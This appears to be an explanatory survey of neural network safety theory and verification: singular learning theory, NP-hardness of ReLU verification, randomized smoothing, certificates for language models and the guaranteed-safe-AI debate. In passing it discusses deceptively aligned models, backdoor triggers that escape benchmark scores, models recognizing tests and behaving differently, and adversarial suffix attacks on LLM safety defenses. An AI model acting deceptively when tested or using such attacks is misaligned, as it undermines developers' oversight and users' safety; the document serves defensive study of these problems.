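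n × ℓ(u) + λ(u) × ln n,

plus a constant that is the same for every region. Here λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, and has no connection with the λ of wide networks. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains it through volume: the amount of weight space with a loss within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ. With a single weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2 and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = 1/4. The second valley is flatter, so more weights are almost as good as the best one.

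Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example than a complex solution's, but its learning coefficient is 10 lower. The log odds in favor of the simple solution are then 10 ln n − 0.01n, where n is the number of examples. At 1,000 examples this is about 59, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly likely. The two terms cancel at about 9,100 examples, and at 20,000 the complex solution is overwhelmingly likely.

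Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence in transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. Training first approached a solution that worked on new rules, then settled on a more complex one that had memorized the training rules. This supports the theory's qualitative prediction, although the formula describes the effect of the number of examples, while the experiment tracked training steps. Hoogland acknowledges that the theory treats training as idealized Bayesian inference, and that researchers have to check whether its predictions hold for the algorithms developers use.

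### The case for such theories in alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment depends on understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure generalizes. Training data rarely determine a single solution. Two networks can perform equally well on them while computing their answers in different ways, and may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A deceptively aligned model and an aligned one could differ in this way. Most alignment methods, such as further training on good examples or on human preferences, work by changing the data, so developers need this understanding to know what the methods achieve.

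The formula above also implies that training may favor a simple, misaligned shortcut over a more complex solution that the developer intended, even though the full data favor the intended solution. The formula does not establish whether misaligned solutions are in fact simpler. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the simpler solution was the one that generalized.

One objection is that developers have made great progress by trial and error and may be able to align models the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that technologies pushed to extremes have tended to need theory, and give steam engines as an example. Hoogland recounts that after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. This was decades before thermodynamics, so the first safety measures did not need the theory.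 But pressure tests work because a boiler responds to pressure the same way in a test as in use, whereas a language model may be able to recognize its tests and behave differently during them.

A second objection is that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but they concede that the objection may still be correct.

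### When someone chooses the exception

If a theory of typical behavior showed that only one training run in a million produces a deceptive model, a developer who trains honestly could rely on that result. But it wouldn't protect a customer who receives weights from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier could choose to deliver one of the rare deceptive models.

The perceptron shows the same problem for inputs. A student with 10,000 weights, trained on a million examples, has an error of about 0.6%. Its inputs have a length of about 100, but a typical one lies only about one unit from the student's boundary. An adversary can change the student's answer by moving the input just across that boundary. About half the time, the teacher's boundary is slightly farther on, so the teacher's answer stays the same and the student is now wrong. In the other half, the adversary also has to move the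 input sideways, usually by about another unit. For roughly 99% of inputs, a change of at most 3% of the input's length is enough to make the student wrong.

More training data hardly protects the student against an adversary. Doubling the number of examples halves the angle between the student's boundary and the teacher's, which halves the student's error. The region where student and teacher disagree becomes thinner, but it is no farther from a typical input. The learning curve is correct at every point, but it does not measure how easily an adversary can cause a mistake.

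### Turning typical-case results into worst-case ones

Some typical-case methods do give worst-case guarantees, such as the majority vote that Haussler and colleagues studied in 1994. The learner gives every rule a weight in advance, predicts each label by weighted vote among the rules that have fit so far, and then learns the correct label. Whenever the vote is wrong, rules with at least half the remaining weight were wrong, and the learner discards them. If the true rule started with one millionth of the total weight, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, because a twentieth would leave less weight than the true rule has. This holds even if an adversary picks the rule and every input.

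The argument requires that the true rule was on the list with a reasonable weight, that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction, and that the learner can compute the vote, which is impractical for large networks. It limits the number of mistakes, but an adversary can still choose when they happen, so the guarantee is of little use if one mistake could be catastrophic.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, attempt a similar step for changes to a network's weights. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 lowered the share of coding problems the model solved only from 88% to 86%, but at 0.006 the model solved none. They call the region where performance stays nearly flat a basin, and found that larger models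 have wider basins. When they instead changed the weights in the most harmful direction they could find, even the smallest change they tried destroyed every ability they measured.

Their bridge between the two is a theorem from earlier work on a technique called randomized smoothing. Let p be the model's average score on some benchmark, between 0 and 1, after adding noise of standard deviation σ to its weights. Suppose an adversary then moves the original weights by a distance r in any direction, and someone adds fresh noise of the same size. The new average score is at least

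Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The theorem holds because the noise hides small changes. If r is much smaller than σ, the noisy versions of the old and new weights are statistically close, so no score can differ much between them.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use noise with σ = 0.003 and a safety score p of at least 0.9. The guaranteed score falls to 50% when the weights have moved by about 0.0038, and to 2% at 0.01, which they list as the guaranteed region. Noise of this size moves the weights by about 251, because small changes to 7 billion weights add up. The basin therefore extends about 65,000 times as far in most directions as the 0.0038 at which the guarantee falls to 50%. A better proof would need further facts about the network to close this gap. If the score dropped from 1 to 0 across a flat boundary 0.0038 away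 in weight space, the noisy model would still score 0.9 on average, but an adversary could reach the boundary by moving straight toward it.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, moves the weights well beyond the guaranteed distance. Training on harmful examples moved them by 0.071, and training on ordinary instructions moved them by 0.25 to 3.14. To guarantee even a 50% score at a distance of 0.071, a model would have to tolerate noise of about 0.055, nine times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B could no longer solve any coding problems.

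Chen and colleagues show that developers can widen the basin by adding noise during training. In a small model with 127 million weights trained this way, fine-tuning raised the loss on the original kind of text from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 after ordinary training. This is evidence that training with noise helps a model keep its abilities during ordinary fine-tuning, which is a milder test than changing the weights in a direction chosen by an adversary.

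The theorem also depends on the noise being added last. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could add it after fine-tuning, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The score covers a fixed set of inputs, so a backdoor may not affect it if those inputs don't include the trigger. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to altered inputs by treating a changed word as a small change to the network's first layer. They describe this extension as heuristic and exclude larger disruptions such as random capitalization, which can change how the model splits the text into tokens.

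## How hard is it to prove that a network has no bad input?

A theory of typical behavior can predict how often networks fail, but it cannot determine whether a particular network has a bad input. In the verification problem, a verifier receives a network's weights, a set X of inputs and a property of the output, and must decide whether any input in X violates the property. For example, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and the property might be that the network answers "stop sign".

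Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z). It is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Theorists usually describe X and the property by linear inequalities. If the verifier knew which ReLUs were on, it could treat the network as a linear function and use linear programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities efficiently, to find a bad input with that on-off pattern or rule one out. But k ReLUs have 2ᵏ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

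One pattern is enough to prove that a bad input exists, because anyone can check it with a linear program. Sälzer and Lange (2022) used this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* to show that the search for a bad input is in NP. Proving that there is no bad input means ruling out every pattern, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

### From a formula to a network

Katz and colleagues set out to prove that verification is NP-hard by turning any 3-CNF formula into a network that has a bad input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it combines three operations:

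- "Not" computes 1 − x.
- "Or" computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms.
- "And" adds up the outputs of all m clauses. The total is m only if every clause outputs 1.

In the clause "not x₁, or x₂, or not x₃", all three terms are 0 when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, so the clause outputs 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. Changing x₃ to 0 makes the last term 1, and the output rises to 1 − max(0, 0) = 1. If all three terms are 1, the output is still 1 − max(0, −2) = 1. Without the ReLU it would be 3, and a clause with several true terms could make up for a clause with none.

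This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any number. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this fails, because with ε = 0.1 an input of 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause outputs 1 even if no assignment satisfies the formula.

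Their repair uses the distance |x − ½|, which two ReLUs can compute as max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x). For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance is ½ at the two ends and smaller everywhere else. In a compact version of the proof, the network outputs

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where the left-hand sum runs over the n variables, the right-hand sum runs over the clauses, and sⱼ is the total of the terms in clause j. The output reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause has a true term. The property to verify is that the output stays below n/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1.

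Sälzer and Lange's example formula joins the clause above with "x₁, or x₂, or x₃" and "not x₂, or x₃, or x₄". The compact network for this formula has four inputs and 11 ReLUs. An output of 2 counts as bad. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies the formula, and the network outputs 2. The output is 1 for (1, 0, 1, 0), which violates one clause, and 0 for (½, ½, ½, ½). A verifier that could always decide efficiently whether such a network with n inputs can output n/2 would solve 3-SAT efficiently, so verification is NP-hard.

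The compact network has only one layer of ReLUs, so verification can be hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and constant is one of three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

### Settling for an approximate answer

A developer might not need the exact size, r₀, of the smallest change that makes a network err. A guarantee of safety up to some smaller size r would still be useful if r₀/r were not too large. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep this ratio below about ln n for networks with n neurons, unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. Their result measures a change by adding up the sizes of the changes to each input number. The proof starts from the set cover problem,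 which asks for the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element, and which is hard to solve even approximately.

On small trained networks, the fast methods in the same paper came within a factor of two to three of the true minimum. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that every fast algorithm does badly on some networks.

The largest output a network can reach is even harder to approximate. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is NP-hard within any factor. They construct networks whose largest output is 1 if some hard problem has a solution and at most 0 if it does not. Even an estimate that may be off by a factor of a million would distinguish the two cases, and so would solve the hard problem.

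Another way to certify robustness uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's score for "stop sign" is 10 points above its score for any other label, and that lead has a Lipschitz constant of 5, no change to the input smaller than 2 can alter the answer. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) showed that, for two common ways of measuring distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this constant to within a factor much smaller than N, the length of the network's description.

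### Do few inputs make the problem easier?

The network built from a formula needs one input per variable, so verification may be hard only when there are many inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs. In a network with d inputs and one layer of n ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off across a flat boundary, and the n boundaries divide the input space into regions. The verifier needs one linear program per region. For a fixed d, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to nᵈ. With 1,000 ReLUs, the maximum is about 500,000 regions for two inputs and 2.7 × 10²³ for ten. Each additional layer of ReLUs can multiply the number of regions by roughly nᵈ again.

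For any fixed number of inputs d and number of layers, this takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. It would be much better to have an algorithm that takes g(d) × Nᶜ steps, where g can be any function and c does not depend on d. If it took 2ᵈ × N² steps, ten inputs would require about 1,000 × N² steps instead of something like N¹⁰. Whether such an algorithm exists was an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues proved that none exists, under a standard assumption about cliques.

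A clique is a group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. The assumption is that no algorithm can find cliques of k nodes in g(k) × Nᶜ steps. Froese and colleagues use a version in which every node has one of k colors and the clique must contain one node of each color. They build a neural network with one input per color, and each input's value selects a node of that color.

Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, and the blue nodes 4 and 8. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike, so the network can add a point to its output when the red input is 1 or 2, and another when the blue input is 4 or 8. If the graph connects node 2 to node 4, the network also adds a point when the two inputs sum to 6. Froese and colleagues choose the numbers so that no two red-blue pairs have the same sum. The output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 points if the graph has a clique with all k colors,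 and otherwise stays at least one point lower. The network has only k inputs, so a verifier that was fast for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques quickly.

Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, where W[1] is a class of problems that includes clique-finding. Depth alone can also make verification hard. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

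### What NP-hardness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time certifier is both sound and complete for all ReLU networks. A sound polynomial-time certifier can still accept many networks. As with 3-SAT, the result implies only that some instances are hard. The proof constructs these instances by converting formulas into networks, and it doesn't show that training produces similar networks.

Katz and colleagues expected their verifier to perform poorly in the worst case, but found that it could often ignore many of the ReLUs. The verifier proved that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. But Weng and colleagues note that checking a network of this size around a single input can take a few hours. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so typical trained networks could still be either easy or hard to verify.

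NP-hardness also does not rule out proofs for networks designed to be checked. The verifier in the theorem must handle any network, but a developer can choose which network to build. If simple bounds show that all but 20 of a network's ReLUs are always on or always off over the set X, a verifier can settle the question by solving about a million linear programs, however many ReLUs the network has in total. Restricting the architecture can also help. Froese and colleagues show that when a network's weights force its output to be a convex function of its input, one version of the Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time. Practical verifiers use such structure.

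Most complexity theorists believe that, whatever proof format a certifier accepts, some networks without bad inputs have no proof of polynomial length. A faster way to search for proofs would not help with those networks, but a developer who wants a certificate can avoid them.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The assumption that P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so one that takes 2^√n steps could still exist. To prove stronger lower bounds, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

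OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that works for clauses of any fixed length. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) in Computational Complexity. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, using an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

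Verification is still NP-hard, because the reduction from 3-SAT does not use the hypothesis. The new running times are also far from polynomial. P versus NP was still open in December, when Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although they could still be true:

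| Problem | Lower bound that assumed the hypothesis | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output ever exceeds zero (Froese and colleagues) | The exponent of N grows in proportion to the number of inputs, or to the number of layers if the inputs are fixed | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs |
| Largest output, within any factor (Froese and colleagues) | The exponent of N grows in proportion to the number of inputs | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs |
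| Exact Lipschitz constant (Froese and colleagues) | The same | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs |
| Smallest harmful change, within a factor of about ln n (Weng and colleagues) | About 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some c between 0 and 1 | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
| Lipschitz constant, within a factor of nearly N (Jordan and Dimakis) | No polynomial-time algorithm | The same conclusion, unless P = NP |

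Froese and colleagues had derived similar bounds for deciding whether a network can produce every possible output, whether it ever gives two inputs the same output, and whether its output is convex or always zero. They had also derived bounds for deciding whether one layer of ReLUs could replace two, and whether one zonotope (a shape formed by adding line segments) contains another. All of these bounds are now unsupported too.

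These bounds had implied that checking the regions one by one was essentially the best possible method. An algorithm that takes about N^√d steps is now conceivable, though the refutation does not provide one. For 100 inputs, it would take about N¹⁰ steps instead of N¹⁰⁰. The refutation also leaves open the assumption about cliques, which is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so there is still good reason to doubt that the exponent can be independent of d.

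In practice, nothing changes for verifiers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method behind today's practical 3-SAT solvers. Translating a network into a formula would also make the problem much larger, because the usual translation adds variables for every step of binary arithmetic. A collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs but about 13,000 weights, so its formula would have well over 13,000 variables. Even if the constant in the exponent were 1, the running-time bound would be more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2³⁰⁰ for trying every on-off pattern of the ReLUs.

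## Which worst-case properties can be certified today?

Verification is NP-hard, so every practical certification method involves a compromise. Interval bounds are fast but fail to certify many networks that have the property. Branch and bound can settle any case in principle, but it may take too long. Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size, but it certifies a noisy version of the network, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

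### Interval bounds

This method computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit in the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b + 1, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 3. Its lowest possible value is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and its highest is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. A ReLU turns the range [−2, 3] into [0, 3]. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. The final range contains every output the network can produce, so the method is sound.

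The range is often far too wide. In the earlier toy network, max(0, x) − max(0, x), now with x between −2 and 2, each unit's output lies in [0, 2]. The method therefore gives a range of [−2, 2] for their difference, although the true output is always 0. A difference of 2 would require x to be 2 for one unit and at most 0 for the other, but the intervals don't capture the fact that both units have the same input.

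Bounding max(0, x) with straight lines keeps some of the lost information. For x between −2 and 2, max(0, x) lies between the lines x/2 and 1 + x/2. The output is therefore at most (1 + x/2) − x/2 = 1 and, by the same argument, at least −1, a range half as wide as [−2, 2]. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, but slopes of exactly 0 or 1 give [−2, 2] again. The best current verifiers search for good slopes.

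### Branch and bound

The remaining slack comes from not knowing whether the units are on or off. If x is at most 0, both are off and the output is 0 − 0 = 0. If x is at least 0, both equal x and the output is x − x = 0. The two cases cover every input, so the output is always 0.

Branch and bound applies this idea to larger networks. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they do not prove the property, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and computes tighter bounds for each. It drops every case where the bounds prove the property, splits the others again, and stops if it finds an input that violates the property. Fixing every ReLU gives an exact answer, but k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so the method is practical only if the verifier can drop most cases early.

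*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violates it in 1,182. A deliberately basic entry, which used linear bounds without splitting or a graphics processor, proved the property in 544.

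Three verifiers settled all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems originally took days. Four verifiers also settled all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT formulas. The networks in this set resemble the ones in the NP-hardness proof, but the formulas were random and fairly small, with up to 100 variables.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition included 18 problems about its largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved the property in all of them. Some of these problems allowed changes to a single pixel, while others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input numbers. But α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 problems about two small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each, even though no input number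 could change by more than 1/255 of its range. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and these are harder to bound.

Anyone can check a bad input by running the network on it, but trusting a claim that none exists requires trusting the verifier's code. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a transformer benchmark. This benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof because its creators had removed most images with known bad inputs. On other benchmarks, the competition's organizers penalized ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden bad inputs meant to expose false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

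### How much accuracy can developers certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Developers can raise it by including the worst-case loss, estimated from interval bounds, in the training objective. Ladner and colleagues report that, on six networks trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN still failed to finish 5% of the 60,000 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods for ReLU networks in every setting it tested.

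Another option is to build a network that is easy to certify. Computing a Lipschitz constant is hard in general, but a developer can design a network to keep it from exceeding 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only operations that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. A chain of such operations cannot increase the distance either, so a single run gives a certificate based on the top label's lead over the others. The paper's networks have up to 2 billion weights, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

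These certificates measure a change to an image by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. A change of length 1 can take one color value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or it can be spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, moving each by less than 1/255 of that range.

| Source | Test images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
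|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every value | 84% | 66% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 57% | 35% |
| Ladner and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 in every value | 42% | 28% |
| Hu and colleagues, 512 million weights | CIFAR-10 | total length 108/255 | 93% | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion weights | ImageNet | total length 36/255 | 57% | 41% |
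| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion weights | ImageNet | total length 1 | 41% | 22% |

Training for certification also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for changes of 8/255 mislabels 43% of these images, compared with 16% for the one trained for 2/255. Larger networks help, but even the largest changes in the table are barely visible.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing works without knowledge of a classifier's weights. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input x, runs the classifier f on each copy, and returns the most common label. If f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p, the certificate depends on how far that probability can fall when an adversary moves x by a distance r.

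In the worst case, f answers A on exactly those noisy images that become rarest, relative to before, when the adversary moves x. For Gaussian noise, these are the images farthest back along the direction of the move, so the boundary of A is flat and lies straight in the adversary's path. Only the noise in that direction matters, and f answers A if this noise is below some threshold t. As before, let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since the probability of A is p at the start, Φ(t/σ) = p, which gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move, the noise has to stay below t − r, and the probability of this is

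Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is the formula that bounded changes to a network's weights, now applied to its inputs. Label A remains the most common as long as this probability exceeds ½, so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No change to the input with length less than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling. If f answers A on all of 1,000 noisy copies, the rule of 3 gives p ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.37. Getting the same answer on all of a million copies would raise R only to about 2.26. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers p. One remedy is to remove the noise before classifying, using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. Methods that do this lead the ImageNet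 comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), which offers a less accurate alternative that runs 9 to 12 times faster.

### Certificates for language models

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, first tested existing defenses against an attacker who knows both the model's weights and the defense. Their attack adds a suffix to a harmful request and keeps improving it until the model complies. They tried four deterministic defenses, such as filters for odd-looking text and added safety prompts, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other. They stress that these defenses are still the most practical, because real attackers usually know much less.

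Defenses that randomly alter the prompt scored 62% to 88% against the same attack, but perhaps only because randomness makes successful suffixes harder for the attack to find. Chen and colleagues note that a 20-token suffix can contain a plain instruction not to answer the question, which can turn a harmful request into a safe one. A detector should treat these two requests differently, yet the attack failed against randomized detectors over 60% of the time at that length. Because a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, Chen and colleagues also computed a guarantee.

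The guarantee extends smoothing from images to text. A detector scores how harmful many randomly altered copies of a prompt are, and the defender averages the scores. To find the worst case, Chen and colleagues again ask which altered texts the adversary's edit would make rarest, and assume that the detector recognizes harm only in those texts, as far as its original average score allows.

Suppose the defender scores many copies of each prompt, hiding each token with probability 0.9, and the average score for a harmful prompt is 0.99. If the adversary changes d tokens, all of them are hidden in a fraction 0.9ᵈ of the copies, which look the same as before. The average score can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵈ. It is at least 0.52 after six changes, but the lower bound drops to 0.47 after seven. If the detector raises an alarm at 0.5, the defender can certify detection for up to six changes.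 The high starting score requires a detector that can recognize harm from about a tenth of the text.

Using a method that replaced tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, Chen and colleagues certified the verdicts of a safety detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens or an added suffix of 6.41 tokens. The guarantee holds against every possible attack within those limits, but rewording a sentence easily changes more than two tokens. It also covers only the detector's verdict on the prompt. The method could in principle certify the safety of a model's answers, but Chen and colleagues do not expect a useful bound without more information about the network.

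The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defense that also alters prompts at random, relies on the strong assumption that an adversarial suffix always fails once k of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the attack success rate falls exponentially with the number of changed characters but does not reach zero. For one attack on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 5% at six changed characters. They use such curves to calculate how many altered copies of a prompt a defender needs. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it is no longer worst-case because it covers only attacks that behave like the measured ones.

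### Conversations and staying on topic

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate how often long conversations produce catastrophic answers, rather than certifying the worst case. They argue that every language model gives such an answer in some conversation, so knowing that one exists doesn't help compare models. They sample sequences of questions at random according to fixed rules. In one version, the simulated attacker moves closer to a harmful goal whenever the model answers and backs off whenever it refuses. A second model judges the answers, and Wang and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer.

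For the worst model, the lower end of that interval reached 70%. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest. A high lower bound is strong evidence of danger, provided the judge is accurate, but a low upper bound is much weaker evidence of safety because a real attacker does not have to draw questions from the same distribution.

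Limiting a chatbot to one subject allows a guarantee for every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x. The system accepts y only if L(y|x), its probability under L, is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected proposals it declines to answer. Whatever the prompt, the probability that the system outputs y is then at most

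T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The proof has two cases. If L(y|x) is above the limit, the system never accepts y. Otherwise, L proposes y with probability no greater than the limit on each of the T attempts. The guide does not take the prompt as input, so an attacker cannot influence it.

Suppose L gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token, so the answer passes a limit of 4 (k = 2). If L also gives each token of an off-topic answer 0.1 but G gives it only 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the test rejects the answer. An attacker could find a prompt that lowers L's probability for the off-topic answer to 0.04 per token. The ratio would then be 4 and the answer would pass, but L would propose a given ten-token answer only about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

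This bound applies to a single exact answer. If there were 10¹⁵ off-topic answers of ten tokens, the individual bounds would add up to more than 1, so they wouldn't limit the total probability of an off-topic answer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all forbidden answers, and use a finite set of examples instead. In their example, a service that receives ten requests per second may give one forbidden answer a year, which requires a bound of about 10⁻⁹. If the list contains a thousand answers, each needs a bound a thousand times lower to guarantee that rate.

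### A proof covers only the property written down

A certificate that a medical chatbot stays on topic would still be correct if the chatbot recommended a fatal dose. It would not protect the patient, because the developer certified the wrong property. Researchers call this the specification problem, which a faster verifier does not solve.

The gap between the stated property and the intended one can be large, even for images. One benchmark in the verification competition moves a robot's camera around a room. The winner settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark tests filters for chatbots, including one that recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies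 them. The verifier checks a box of numbers that contains a set of known rewordings. A proof does not cover rewordings outside the box, and it does not check whether the language model represents sentences correctly.

No formula defines harm for language models, so the certificates above use a detector's score, a judge model's verdict or a list of forbidden answers instead, and each of these can be wrong.

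### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes to specify an AI system's effects on the world instead of its outputs. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The verifier may instead prove a bound on the probability of a violation. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded a program on this approach, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed.

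The verification competition includes something close to a small example of checking a network against a world model and a specification. Networks with up to 680,000 weights predict settings for a power grid, and equations for alternating current serve as the world model. The specification limits how far the predicted settings may violate constraints such as the capacity of transmission lines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems.

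In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the real world only as far as its mathematical model of the world is accurate. In the competition, for example, two verifiers settled all 80 problems about the stability of a drone's controller, but the "drone" in those problems is a small neural network trained to imitate a real one. The proofs do not cover anything that this network gets wrong. Dickson argued that the problem is much worse for the most serious threats, such as engineered pathogens, because nobody can model biology or human behavior in enough detail or measure the starting conditions.

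Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders of the approach argue that the world model can be deliberately cautious rather than exact, allowing a range of behavior that includes the real behavior, much as interval bounds contain the true output. The specification can rule out particular harms without capturing everything people value. Developers can also start with narrow tasks and add a monitor that hands control to a simple backup system when measurements contradict the model.

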